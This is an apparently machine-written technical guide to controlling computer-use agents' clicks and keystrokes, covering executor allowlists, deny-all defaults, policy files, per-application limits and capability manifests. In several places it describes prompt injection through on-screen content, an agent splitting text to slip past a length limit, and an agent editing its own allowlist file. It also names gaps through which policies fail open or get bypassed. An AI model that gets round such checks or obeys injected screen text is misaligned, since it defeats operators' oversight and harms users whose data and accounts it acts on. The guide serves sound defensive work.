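# Controlling simulated keyboard, mouse and touch input from computer-use agents: allowlisted input types and postcondition checks

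## How a computer-use agent controls the keyboard, mouse and touchscreen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, much as a person does. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks, keystrokes and touches. These are usually called injected input because a program generates them instead of a physical device. Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), OpenAI and Google offer models that can work this way, for jobs such as office administration and software testing.

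Anyone who runs a computer-use agent has to decide which inputs may reach the machine and find out whether those inputs worked. A common way to restrict inputs is an allowlist, a list of permitted inputs, with a deny-all default, which means the system refuses everything that is not on the list. Checking whether an input worked requires a postcondition, a statement about the interface or application that must be true afterwards if the input succeeded. For example, a postcondition might be that the form now shows the new number and no error message. Both controls depend on how an input travels from the model to the screen.

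### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the phone number in a customer form and save the form. The agent needs three inputs: a triple click on the old number to select it, the new number as text, and a click on the Save button. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a loop for developers in which the click on Save goes through the following steps.

1. The developer's application captures the screen and sends the model a screenshot of the form.
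2. The model returns a request, which consists of the name of an action and its arguments: here `left_click` at the coordinates 1100, 800. Nothing has happened on the machine yet, because the request is only structured text.
3. The executor, an ordinary program that receives the model's requests, turns this one into an injected input and sends it to the machine.
4. The executor returns a result to the model. For a click, a short text such as "OK" is enough.
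5. A new screenshot goes to the model, which either requests another action or ends the job with a text answer to the user.

OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle and compares the executor to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". In both companies' tools, the model can also put several actions in one response, and the executor runs them in order.

In step 3, the executor must convert the model's coordinates from screenshot pixels to screen pixels before it clicks. The screenshot is often smaller than the screen because the models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's sample code, for example, shrinks a screenshot of 1512 by 982 pixels by a factor of about 0.88, to 1330 by 864. The executor then has to divide the model's coordinates by 0.88, so 1100, 800 in the screenshot becomes 1250, 909 on the screen. Without this division, it would click 150 pixels too far to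 the left and 109 too high, and on a crowded form it may well hit a different button.

The "OK" in step 4 means only that the executor accepted the input for sending. The reply is the same whether the form saved, the program rejected the number as too short, or the click landed on empty background.

Every requested click and keystroke passes through the executor, so rules about input naturally belong there. The executor can apply them whether or not the model follows them. But they cover only actions that go through the executor as input. Anthropic's starting example gives Claude a command-line tool and a text editor tool alongside the screen controls, and OpenAI offers a mode in which the model writes and runs short scripts. An agent with either of these can change files without clicking anything.

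### The inputs a model can request

Anthropic's August 2026 toolset has 17 actions, which the company calls members. Each has a fixed name that a rule can refer to, and developers can switch each one off individually. Three members observe, one waits, and the other 13 send input to the machine. These 13 are the tool's input types, the kinds of injected input that a rule can name.

| Group | Members | What the executor does |
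|---|---|---|
| Observing | `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position` | Returns the whole screen, one region at full resolution, or the position of the pointer |
| Waiting | `wait` | Pauses for up to 300 seconds |
| Clicking | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click` | Clicks at given coordinates or, without any, wherever the pointer is |
| Moving and dragging | `mouse_move`, `left_click_drag`, `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` | Moves the pointer, drags between two points, or presses and releases the button separately |
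| Scrolling | `scroll` | Turns the wheel a given number of clicks in one of four directions |
| Keyboard | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` | Enters text, presses a key or combination, or holds it down for up to 300 seconds |

Observing and acting overlap more than the table shows. Moving the pointer without clicking can open a menu or a preview. Taking a screenshot changes nothing on the machine, but it exposes everything on the screen to the model, which could include confidential data such as an open payroll sheet.

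Some input types also allow more than their names suggest. `key` can submit a form with Return, save a file with Ctrl+S or switch windows with Alt+Tab, and a single request can repeat a key up to 100 times. Clicks and scrolls accept held modifier keys as an argument, so a `left_click` with Ctrl may open a link in a new tab instead of the current one. Different input types can also produce the same result. The agent in the example could save the customer form by clicking Save, by pressing Ctrl+S if the program supports it, or by moving the pointer to Save and then pressing and releasing the mouse button in two separate requests.

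OpenAI groups the same actions into nine broader types: `click`, `double_click`, `drag`, `move`, `scroll`, `type`, `keypress`, `wait` and `screenshot`. A rule that lists one tool's action types has to be translated before it can apply to another tool.

### Touchscreens

The basic touchscreen gestures are the tap, the long press and the swipe. A tap corresponds closely to a left click, since both need only one point on the screen. A long press also needs a duration, and it often opens a menu or starts a selection. A swipe needs a start and an end point, like a mouse drag, but people mostly use it to scroll. A touchscreen has no pointer that stays in place between actions, no second mouse button and usually no Ctrl key.

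Tools for desktops and browsers therefore need some changes before they work on a phone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes the changes made for AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on Android phones. The testers excluded eight of the model's predefined web-browsing functions, including those for hovering, key combinations and drag-and-drop. They then added `open_app`, `long_press_at` and `go_home` as custom functions, which developers can declare through the programming interface with a name, a description and a set of parameters. `long_press_at` took x and y coordinates, like the existing `click_at`. None of the three is a swipe, although the prompt told the model to scroll for anything out of view.

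The testers also tried Claude on the same phones, using an earlier version of Anthropic's tool. They told Claude that 11 of its actions were unavailable, including every mouse click except the left click, and gave it custom functions for opening an app, long-pressing, returning to the home screen and going back.

In the prompt, the models were instructed to edit text only with the `type` function and not to use the on-screen keyboard. Tapping that keyboard also enters text, so a rule that forbids typing but permits taps anywhere on a phone does not prevent text entry.

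In June 2026, Google moved these abilities into a general-purpose model that can control browsers, mobile devices and desktops, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

### Why a click is harder to judge than a function call

An `open_app` call names the app to open, such as the calendar, and works wherever the app's icon is. A program that reviews the call can therefore work out from the call alone what it will do, which isn't possible for a gesture such as a tap at 540, 1200.

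The same holds on the desktop. If the customer database had a function called `save_contact` that took the record number and the new telephone number as arguments, a reviewing program could compare both with the user's request. But a left click at 1250, 909 saves the form if the Save button is there, deletes the record if the layout has shifted and a Delete button is there instead, and may grant a permission if a dialog has just appeared on top.

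The effect of a keystroke depends on which window or field has focus, meaning that it currently receives keyboard input. Anthropic's `type` action enters literal text at the current focus, but the request does not specify which window or field that is. If an agent types `rm -r drafts` and presses Return, a text editor only adds a line of text, while a terminal, which runs typed commands, deletes the folder called `drafts`.

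The operating system will not catch a misdirected click. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft point out that such a click is "still a valid system action" and often looks no different from a legitimate one. The agent also acts with the user's own authority, so if the user is logged in to a bank, the agent is too. The researchers add that steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something dangerous, such as downloading a script, writing it to disk and then causing it to run.

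A named function can still be unsafe. For example, a function that sends email can send it to the wrong person. But the address is in the function's arguments, where a rule can check it, whereas a click on a Send button contains no address.

### Where harmful inputs come from

A harmful input can begin with a mistake by the model, with hostile content on the screen, or with the user.

Mistakes need no adversary. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may produce wrong coordinates or take unexpected actions, and that reliability may drop in niche applications or when a task involves several applications at once. Long jobs leave more room for this. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, consists of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and it grades the end state of each against some 27 checkpoints on average.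 There are two ways to add up the results. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas for N tasks with scores sᵢ between 0 and 1:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that scores 1, 0.8 and 0.6 on three tasks gets 80% under partial scoring, which averages the scores, and 33.3% under binary scoring, which counts only tasks completed in full. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* with 77.67% under partial scoring and 44.33% under binary scoring.

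That is about double the binary score of the best agent at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial. The top entry calls for some caution because a second entry for the same model at the same effort setting is lower, at 31.43% binary and 68.31% partial. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, attributes the lower scores to an independent run by Snorkel AI. OpenAI reports 72.6% for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score on only the 82 tasks that run offline, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

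In the launch tests, the agents handled individual clicks and keystrokes well. But they lost track of constraints in the instructions, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification, so an input could land where the model aimed it and still be the wrong one.

The second source is prompt injection, in which text or images in the content an agent reads make it follow someone else's instructions. Screenshots increase the risk because anything an outsider manages to put on the screen reaches the model. Jones and colleagues mention that tooltips and hidden banners could carry injections. In the form example, the customer's comment field might contain a line asking whoever opens the record to export the whole customer list first. OpenAI tells developers to treat screenshots, web pages, emails and documents as untrusted, and to accept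 only direct instructions from the user as permission. Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and automatically scans screenshots for signs of them. But it warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in content against the user's instructions, and advises developers to isolate the agent from sensitive data and actions.

The third source is a user who asks for something harmful, such as a forged invoice. Safety training gives models some defence against such requests when the wording is explicit. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, rewrote harmless-sounding instructions as openly malicious ones and found that agents did substantially less harm.

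For their main experiment, they wrote 300 tasks with benign instructions for a virtual Ubuntu desktop. The danger was either in the environment, such as a phishing page behind an ordinary link, or emerged as the agent worked, such as when a document it had to forward contained confidential passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks, and most of the other agents did so on more than 90%.

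In those rates, a task counts as harmful if any of the agent's three attempts was harmful, so the rate for a single attempt may be lower. In fifty of the tasks, the researchers injected misleading pop-ups into the screen, so the total combines plain misjudgement with prompt injection. However, the researchers set a fairly demanding standard for harm, counting an agent as safe if it opened a phishing page but entered no personal information. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so 73.0% is better evidence that a benign instruction offers little protection than an estimate of how today's agents behave.

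The study's most relevant finding for input control is that the models' safety training led to refusals mainly in the first few steps of a task and rarely later, when the harmful click or keystroke was due. A rule in the executor applies equally to every input, regardless of whether it results from a mistake, an injection or the user's own request.

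## Allowlists of input types with a deny-all default

For the customer form described earlier, an allowlist would need only four entries from Anthropic's toolset: `screenshot`, `triple_click`, `type` and `left_click`. If the model generated a drag or a key combination, the executor would send nothing to the machine and return an error.

### The decision rule

A request, or call, has a name t, such as `left_click`, and arguments a, such as a pair of coordinates. A policy consists of a list D of denied names and a list E of allow entries. An allow entry matches a name either with any arguments or only with certain ones. The executor decides as follows:

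permit(t, a) = yes, if t is not in D and at least one entry in E matches (t, a)

permit(t, a) = no, in every other case

The second line is the deny-all default. An empty policy permits nothing, and nobody has to foresee a dangerous input for it to be refused. The default also makes D partly redundant, because a name without a matching allow entry is refused anyway. A deny entry matters only if an allow entry covers the same name, perhaps because somebody added the allow entry by mistake.

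"Every other case" includes calls for which the policy produces no result. This is common in Rego, a language for writing access rules as small programs. Cua's *Permission policies*, a July 2026 reference for the executor Cua Driver, contains a Rego rule that permits typing if the text has at most 500 characters. If the model requests a drag instead, the rule's condition fails and the result is undefined rather than "false". Cua Driver blocks the call if the result is undefined or the evaluation ends in an error. An executor that blocked calls only on an explicit "false" would send the drag.

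The executor also has to refuse a request that lacks an argument a rule depends on. For example, if a rule permits clicks only in the left half of the screen and the model sends a `left_click` without coordinates, the executor can't check whether the click would land there.

A deny-all default does not protect against an allow rule that is too broad. For example, the Rego rule `allow if { input.tool != "shell_execute" }` works as a blocklist, because it permits every tool except the one that runs typed commands.

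### New and renamed input types

An allowlist permits only the input types it names, while a blocklist permits every type the tool offers except those it names. The two can permit the same types when they are written. But if the vendor later adds a new type to the tool, it is on neither list, so the allowlist refuses it and the blocklist permits it.

Renaming an action can also let it past a blocklist. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, in a version from June 2026, has a sample configuration for phones that excludes eight browser functions, including `key_combination`, `hover_at` and `scroll_document`. Five of the eight names don't appear in the action tables of Google's *Computer use*, the guide for newer Gemini models, where the closest equivalents of these three are `hotkey`, `move` and `scroll`. A developer who switched to the newer actions but kept the old blocklist would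 not block `hotkey`, `move` or `scroll`.

With an outdated allowlist that contained `click_at`, the executor would instead refuse `click`. The agent would get stuck at its first click, which is inconvenient, but the developer would notice immediately.

A name alone may not identify an input either. Anthropic's computer and browser toolsets share names such as `screenshot` and `key`, and a developer's own tool may use them too. Anthropic's *Tool reference* therefore tells developers to identify each call by both its toolset and its name. An allowlist needs the same pairs, or else permission to press keys in the browser also applies to the desktop. Cua Driver converts the outdated name `type_text_chars` to `type_text` before it evaluates a policy, so one entry covers both.

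An allowlist of names also gives no protection when a permitted type becomes more powerful. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 toolset added an option to repeat a key, so a `key` entry written for the previous version now permits much more than its author intended. Cua's *Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a changelog, records a similar change to `browser_type`, which can now replace the contents of a field as well as add to them. After an update, somebody has to check what the permitted types can do as well as which types are new.

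### How Cua Driver evaluates a call

Cua Driver runs on macOS, Windows and Linux and sends clicks and keystrokes for any agent that connects to it. Cua added permission policies to it in mid-July 2026, according to Cua's *Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). Administrators can write a policy in Rego or in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. With a YAML policy, the driver checks each call in up to four steps, stopping at the first that produces a decision.

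1. If the tool is in `deny.tools`, the driver refuses the call.
2. If the tool is in `allow.tools`, the driver permits the call with any arguments.
3. If `allow.rules` contains a rule for the tool and the arguments meet all its conditions, the driver permits the call.
4. Otherwise, the driver refuses the call.

A short policy for the customer form might look like this:

```yaml
deny:
  tools: [shell_execute]
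allow:
  tools: [get_window_state, click]
  rules:
    - tool: type_text
      constraints:
        text: {max_length: 20}
```

Four calls by the agent would each end at a different step:

| Call | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `shell_execute` with a command that lists files | 1 | Refused, because the tool is on the deny list |
| `click` on the phone number field | 2 | Permitted, as it would be anywhere else on the screen |
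| `type_text` with `+44 20 7946 0123` | 3 | Permitted, because the text has 16 characters |
| `hotkey` with Ctrl+S | 4 | Refused, because no entry mentions `hotkey` |

Step 4 would have refused `shell_execute` even without the deny list. Refusing Ctrl+S achieves little here, since the agent can save the form by clicking Save. It can also click Delete, because the policy permits clicks anywhere.

When the driver refuses a call, it returns an error with the tool's name and the reason. If a text is too long, the error also includes the limit. This helps the model find another way to do the job, whether or not the operator wants it to. For example, a model that learns of a 20-character limit can type 40 characters in two calls. The driver applies each limit to one call at a time, and policies do not restrict how many calls an agent makes, as Cua acknowledges in its October 2026 guide, *Set permissions*.

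### A limit that never applies

The full example policy in Cua's July reference contains an easily made mistake that leaves its scroll limit unenforced. It lists `scroll` in `allow.tools`, and again in `allow.rules` with the condition that the amount must be between −20 and 20. If the agent asks to scroll by 500, the driver first checks the deny list, which doesn't contain `scroll`. In step 2, it finds `scroll` in `allow.tools`, which permits any arguments, and sends the input. It would have checked the limit only in step 3.

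Changing the order of the steps would not help. If step 3 came first, the rule would fail to match, and the driver would move on and match the unconditional entry. The decision rule requires only that "at least one entry" match, so an entry without conditions makes every narrower entry for the same tool irrelevant. A limit only works if no other entry permits the tool without it.

Two limits in separate rules can fail in the same way. Suppose one rule permits `type_text` for texts of up to 20 characters, and another permits it for texts that consist only of digits. A text of 5,000 digits passes because it satisfies the second rule. To enforce both limits, the rule's author has to put them in the same rule, because the driver requires all conditions within a rule to hold.

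The example in Cua's October guide no longer has `scroll` on the unconditional list, so the driver would reject a scroll of 500. A long scroll rarely does much harm, but the same duplication with `launch_app` would override a restriction to two browsers and let the agent start any program.

The driver catches some faulty policies at startup, such as a rule whose minimum is higher than its maximum. These checks miss the `scroll` problem because each entry is valid on its own. A policy's author can find such mistakes by making one call that should fail for each limit and confirming that it does. Cua's command-line program can send single calls, and one attempt to scroll by 500 would have revealed the mistake.

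### Missing and broken policy files

The decision rule requires a policy for the executor to evaluate. If the policy file is missing or unreadable, the executor can either refuse all input (failing closed) or carry on without restrictions (failing open). Failing open keeps the agent working, but it removes the restrictions without anyone having decided to remove them.

Cua Driver finds its policy through an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. The variable contains the path to the policy file. What happens when something is wrong with that path has changed since July:

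| Situation at startup | July 2026 reference | October 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| No policy file configured | Driver permits every call | Default mode permits observing, clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging |
| Path configured, but no file there | Driver logs a warning and permits every call | Driver does not start |
| File present but invalid | Driver does not start | Driver does not start |

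Under the July rules, a typo in the policy file stopped the driver, but a typo in the file's path removed every restriction and left only a warning in the log. The agent would have worked normally, perhaps even better, so the operator had little reason to check the log. Anyone who relies on a policy file can test the installed version by moving the file and confirming that the driver does not start.

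Cua's guide describes a policy as "deny by default once set". Someone who installs the driver without setting a policy gets the `standard` mode, in which an agent can type into any window without asking. This mode does restrict some other actions. For instance, the agent needs separate permission to attach to a browser profile in which the user is logged in, and it may not end programs that the driver didn't start.

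Cua offers a `bounded` mode for agents that work unattended. This mode blocks everything outside a capability manifest, a file that lists the permitted tools and the applications and folders they may access. If the launch settings select `bounded` but omit the manifest, the driver does not start. Falling back to `standard` would fail open, because `standard` permits clicks and keystrokes everywhere.

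A drawback of failing closed is that a misplaced policy file stops all work until someone fixes it. Cua Driver loads the policy only once, at startup, so the failure occurs before the task begins rather than halfway through a form.

Restrictions can also be lost when a policy is translated from one program's settings to another's. TanStack, which publishes open-source libraries for web developers, has software that converts a single policy into the settings of several coding agents. According to its documentation, if an agent program has no equivalent for a rule, the software skips the rule with a warning and the run continues. A policy that permits commands by default and lists only the forbidden ones stays permissive in Grok Build and Codex, because neither program enforces the list. These rules cover commands, not clicks, but an input allowlist could lose entries in the same way when someone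 translates it from one tool's action names to another's. A converter that fails closed would refuse to start the agent until someone had dealt with the missing rule.

### What vendors switch on by default

Anthropic enables all 17 members of its computer toolset by default. To disable one, the developer adds an entry to the `configs` setting with the member's name and `enabled: false`. An agent that needs only the four members for the customer form therefore requires 13 such entries.

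Anthropic provides a `default_config` setting for tools that developers connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside software. It applies to the whole set of tools, and settings for individual tools override it. A developer can therefore create a deny-all default by switching everything off in one line, then switch on what the agent needs. The computer toolset has no such parameter, so this is less convenient to do there.

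Still, the 13 exclusions work as an allowlist as long as the toolset's members stay the same. Anthropic adds members only in a new version of the toolset, with a new date in its name, so the list needs rechecking when the developer upgrades. For example, `zoom` was off by default in the previous version of the tool and is on by default in the current one. `zoom` only observes the screen, but a future addition might send input.

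Anthropic's interface also rejects a `configs` entry with an unknown member name. Failing closed in this way is useful because a developer who tries to turn off left clicks but misspells `left_click` gets an error instead of wrongly assuming they are off.

Google's setting, `excluded_predefined_functions`, is a list of exclusions. According to *Class ComputerUse*, a page of Google's programming reference, the request to the model includes the predefined functions by default. Google's desktop environment also has 17 actions, so the customer form again requires 13 exclusions. For websites, Google gives the opposite advice, calling a blocklist "a good starting point" and a more restrictive allowlist "even more secure".

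### Enforcing the list in the executor

Anthropic's and Google's settings determine which functions the model is offered, but not what the developer's machine executes. A model can still request a function it wasn't offered. Anthropic removes disabled functions from the tools that Claude receives, and tells developers to return an error if Claude requests one anyway.

In December 2025, a developer, sarinali, reported that Google's exclusions had failed with two preview models, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Gemini 3 Flash. The bug report, *Exclusion of Tools Are Not Respected for Computer Use*, concerns Google's Python library and includes a short script to reproduce the fault. It is a single developer's report, and Google has since released newer models, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs today. But it shows why a setting on the vendor's side isn't sufficient. Whether the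 fault lies in the library, on the vendor's servers or in the model, the unwanted request reaches the executor, which is the last program that can refuse it.

Neither company's sample executor contains such a check. Anthropic's code looks up the name of the requested member, runs the matching instructions and returns an error if there are none. It doesn't consult `configs`. If a developer disables `left_click` there but leaves the instructions for clicking in the executor, a stray request still produces a click. A check before the lookup closes this gap:

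```python
PERMITTED = {
    ("computer", "screenshot"),
    ("computer", "triple_click"),
    ("computer", "type"),
    ("computer", "left_click"),
}

if (call.toolset_name, call.name) not in PERMITTED:
    return refusal("The policy does not permit this input type.")
```

The developer can generate the vendor's setting from the same list so that the two stay consistent. The vendor's setting is still useful because it keeps the model from planning to use inputs that the executor will refuse. It also makes requests slightly cheaper: disabling `zoom`, for instance, removes about 410 of the roughly 4,500 tokens (the units of text by which Anthropic charges) that the toolset adds to a request.

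The check has to cover everything the executor does, which may be more than the name of a request suggests. In Google's sample executor, a call to `type` first clicks on a position if the request contains coordinates. It then presses the Mac shortcut for "select all", presses Backspace, types the text and, if requested, presses Enter. A developer who excludes `click` and `hotkey` but permits `type` has therefore still permitted a click, a key combination and the submission of a form. An agent using `type` to add a line to a comment could delete the whole comment. To prevent this, the developer can remove the extra steps from the code for `type`, or have the executor check each click and key press against the allowlist just before sending it.

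The executor also needs to report refusals to the model. Anthropic provides an `is_error` field for this, which accompanies a short explanation. When Google's sample executor doesn't recognise a function, it only prints a warning for the developer. The reply to the model then contains the page address and a new screenshot but no error, as it would after a successful input. The older sample code from Google Cloud records the result as `unknown_function` but omits it from the reply. In both cases the model has to infer from an unchanged screenshot that nothing happened, and may well repeat the request.

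### Several actions in one response

Suppose a response contains three actions: a triple click on the phone number, typing the new number, and pressing Return. An executor that checks only the first against the allowlist would send the other two unchecked. Anthropic similarly warns that an application that asks a person to confirm important actions should do so before each one, since a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn.

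If the executor checks each action in a batch only when its turn comes, it may stop partway through. For example, if the allowlist permits `triple_click` and `type` but not `key`, the executor selects and overwrites a number in a form, then blocks the Return keypress that would save the change. When the rules depend only on action names and arguments, the executor can avoid this by checking the whole batch before it sends anything. Rules that depend on screen state, such as which window has focus, still require a check before each action because earlier actions may have changed that state.

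After refusing an action, the executor should not run the rest of the batch. If it refused a click into the comment field but still sent the text meant for that field, the text would go to whichever element had focus. Anthropic tells developers to stop at the first failure and answer every remaining action with a fixed message that it was not executed, so that the model can make a new plan. Google's sample code continues with the next action after an error. That would be reasonable for independent actions, which is how Google Cloud describes the actions in one response, but typing usually depends on the click before it. Developers can avoid the issue by setting Anthropic's tool to return at most one action per turn.

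Some input types come in pairs. Anthropic's toolset has `left_mouse_down` and `left_mouse_up`, and Google's desktop actions also include `key_down` and `key_up`. If a policy permits `key_down` but not `key_up`, or if the executor stops a batch between the two, Ctrl may stay pressed and turn the next permitted click into a Ctrl+click. Keys get stuck this way in practice. In July 2026, Cua changed its driver to clear leftover modifier keys on macOS before typing. An allowlist should contain both halves of a pair or neither, and the executor should release all held keys and buttons whenever it stops a batch.

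### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

An agent can edit its own allowlist if it has write access to the file. Clicks and keystrokes are enough to open the file in a text editor, add a line and save. A prompt injection could lead the agent to make this change, or the agent might make it unprompted to allow a blocked input that it needs to finish its task.

Cua Driver takes its permission settings from whatever program launches it. According to Cua, an agent cannot change them through a tool call, and nobody can reconfigure a running driver without restarting it. An edit to the policy file therefore takes effect only when the driver next starts. After a restart, an operator can check for edits by running `cua-driver status`, which displays a hash of each loaded policy, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the hash differs from that of the approved version, the file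 has changed.

The agent should run under a user account that can't write to the policy file, which is fairly simple to arrange and better than detecting changes afterwards. The account also shouldn't be able to set the environment variables, since anyone who can set them can choose the permission mode. Because policy changes require a restart, the operator can't tighten a policy while the agent is working, but in an emergency they can suspend the whole driver with `cua-driver revoke --all`.

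Organisations can also add a managed policy, which an administrator controls, to the user's own, and a call has to pass both. If a user, or an agent acting with the user's authority, loosens the user policy, the managed policy still blocks whatever it blocked before. Cua Driver puts each call through up to seven layers of checks, including the two policies, the permission mode and the manifest, and each layer can only narrow what the others permit. Within a single file, however, an additional allow entry can only permit more.

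None of this protects against software that bypasses the driver. Cua states that code inside the driver's own process can get around the policies, and that other programs run by the same user are outside the boundary it defends. An input allowlist therefore gives little protection if the agent has an unrestricted terminal, either as a separate tool or as a window it can type into, because the agent could run another program that generates clicks without going through the allowlist.

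### What a strict list costs

A strict allowlist causes tasks to fail if it leaves out an input that the agent turns out to need. For example, dropdown menus and scrollbars can be hard for Claude to operate with the mouse, so Anthropic suggests trying keyboard shortcuts, or Page Down where scrolling has no effect. Anthropic also says that selecting individual spreadsheet cells may require pressing and releasing the mouse button in separate steps or holding a modifier key. An allowlist without `key`, `left_mouse_down` and `left_mouse_up` rules out most of these alternatives.

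Leaving a harmless input type off the allowlist can make the permitted ones riskier. `zoom` changes nothing on the machine, and Anthropic recommends keeping it enabled if clicks land in the right area but miss a small target. Without it, an agent may click the wrong button more often. An agent without `wait` may click before a page has finished loading and hit whatever is there. An allowlist should therefore tightly restrict inputs that change something but permit most inputs that only observe or wait, as long as the screen shows nothing the model shouldn't see.

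Operators can measure how an allowlist affects task completion by running the same tasks twice in a test environment, once with every input type permitted and once with the allowlist. Logs can help explain any difference. Google advises developers to record both the actions that the model suggests and the actions that the client executes, so the suggestions without a matching execution include those the allowlist blocked. If an agent suggested Ctrl+S in nine of 50 runs and then saved the form by clicking in all nine, the operator can leave `hotkey` off the list. If it stopped without saving in six of the nine, the operator has to decide whether those tasks justify the extra permission. Fifty runs may still be too few to reveal inputs that the agent rarely needs, such as pressing Escape to close an unexpected dialog.

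Giving the agent a way to ask for help can prevent some of these failures. One of Google's sample configurations excludes `click` and adds a custom function, `yield_to_user`, which the model calls to hand control back to the user and give a reason. If the task requires clicking a Submit button, the agent can ask the user to click it and then continue.

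## Limits by application, window and text

An allowlist of input types limits how an agent may act, but not what it may act on. The allowlist for the customer form permits `left_click`, so the agent may click Save, Delete or any button in a banking window that the user left open beside the form. A scope rule limits a permitted input type to certain applications, windows or argument values. For example, it might allow clicks only in the customer database or limit typed text to 20 characters.

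To enforce a limit by application, the executor first has to work out which application would receive the input. For a click, this is normally the application whose window is on top at those coordinates. For a keystroke, it is the application with focus. If p stands for that application, the decision rule for allowlists gains a second condition:

permit(t, a, p) = yes, if the allowlist permits (t, a) and the rules for p permit t

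permit(t, a, p) = no, in every other case

If the executor can't identify p, the second line applies and it refuses the input.

### Claude's three levels of control

Anthropic uses limits of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent, and in the Claude Desktop app. Anthropic's *Desktop application* lists three levels of control. An application's category determines its level, and users can't change that level.

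| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | See the application in screenshots | Browsers, trading platforms |
| Click only | Click and scroll | Terminals, code editors |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Everything else |

Anthropic restricts Claude's screen control of browsers, terminals and code editors to steer it towards more precise tools. Claude can use a browser extension, Claude in Chrome, for web pages and a command-line tool, Bash, for commands. Both are faster than screen control.

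The dedicated tools also allow finer rules. In the browser built into the Desktop app, Claude needs approval for each website, and safety classifiers review its clicks and typing there. Approving a whole browser window would instead cover the user's webmail, bank and anything else open in its tabs. Bash can run commands in a sandbox that restricts their access to files and the network, whereas a command typed into a terminal window runs outside that sandbox. The benefit depends on the dedicated tool's settings, though. Anthropic warns that in one mode of Claude in Chrome, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically.

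Trading platforms have no dedicated tool, and Anthropic gives no separate reason for their level. The reason is probably that a single click can place an order. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid trading, but it warns users not to treat that training as a substitute for blocking access.

Full control is meant for programs that Claude can't reach in any other way, such as a hardware control panel, but it is also the default level for any application that the other categories miss. Claude can't access any application until the user approves it. If Anthropic's software failed to recognise an obscure trading program, that approval would give Claude full control of it.

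Viewing carries some risk too, because a prompt injection on a page in a view-only browser could influence what Claude does in an application it fully controls.

### How users approve an application

The first time Claude needs an application in a session, a prompt shows the level of control and the user allows or denies the application. Approval lasts until the session ends, except in coding sessions started by Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. In those sessions, it expires after 30 minutes and Claude has to ask again. The shorter limit makes sense because the user may be away from the computer.

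According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the prompt in the command-line version also lists any extra permissions, such as clipboard access, and the number of other applications that Claude will hide while it works. It includes warnings that access to a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access", that Finder can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change the system. These warnings don't block anything. Approving Finder also lets Claude click the Dock and open other programs from it, though Claude needs separate approval to control them.

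Hiding the other applications helps enforce the rule, because a misplaced click can't land in a window that isn't on the screen. The terminal running Claude Code stays visible to the user but doesn't appear in the screenshots.

The levels were the same in Anthropic's June 2026 documentation as in October, but other parts of the system have changed. In September, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* that Claude can now work in the background while the user does something else. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a November help page for the part of the app that handles office tasks, describes this as the default on macOS 15 or later. Claude asks for permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. Users can return to the old behaviour with a setting also called "Full control", which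 lets Claude take over the screen but doesn't change the level of any application.

The help page also contradicts the table above. It describes investment and cryptocurrency platforms as blocked by default, but according to the table, Claude can view trading platforms. If it can, a screenshot could show the user's account balance. Users who don't want this can add the application to the Desktop app's list of denied apps, but the command-line version has no such list yet.

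On 20 November 2026, Anthropic began extending computer use to its Team and Enterprise plans, according to Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels*, an article on a French technology site. Administrators can block specific applications or allow only those they list, and each user must still approve an application before Claude can control it. Changes to these settings can take time to reach every computer, so an administrator who withdraws access should check the computers themselves to confirm that it has ended.

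### A capability manifest, line by line

Claude's levels apply to whole categories of software. A capability manifest for Cua Driver can instead name a single program. The manifest below would suit an agent that updates customer records on a Mac:

```yaml
version: 3
expires_after: 1h
idle_timeout: 10m

allow:
  tools: [start_session, get_window_state, launch_app, click, type_text, end_session]

resources:
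  apps:
    - bundle_id: com.example.Customers
      launch: true
      windows: all
      terminate: driver_launched
  files:
    read:
      - dir: /Users/agent/forms
        recursive: false
  desktop:
    display: false
```

The file allows a call only if its tool is in `allow.tools` and every resource it touches matches an entry under `resources`. For example, a click in the customer database passes, but the same click in a mail program fails because no entry names that program.

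**`version`** identifies the file format. Manifests in versions 1 and 2 could also list tools under `ask`. The driver still loads these files but now blocks the tools listed under `ask`.

**`expires_after` and `idle_timeout`** limit how long the permissions last, here to one hour in total or ten minutes without activity. Both are optional in the driver's other modes but required in `bounded`, the mode for unattended agents. Without an expiry, a forgotten agent would keep its access indefinitely.

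**`bundle_id`** is the identifier that macOS uses for an application. On Windows and Linux, the manifest gives the full path of the program file instead. `launch: true` lets the agent start the program, but the call must use this exact identifier. The driver doesn't accept the display name because another program could have the same one.

**`windows: all`** covers every window of the application. If the customer database has one window for single records and another for bulk deletion, the agent can click in both.

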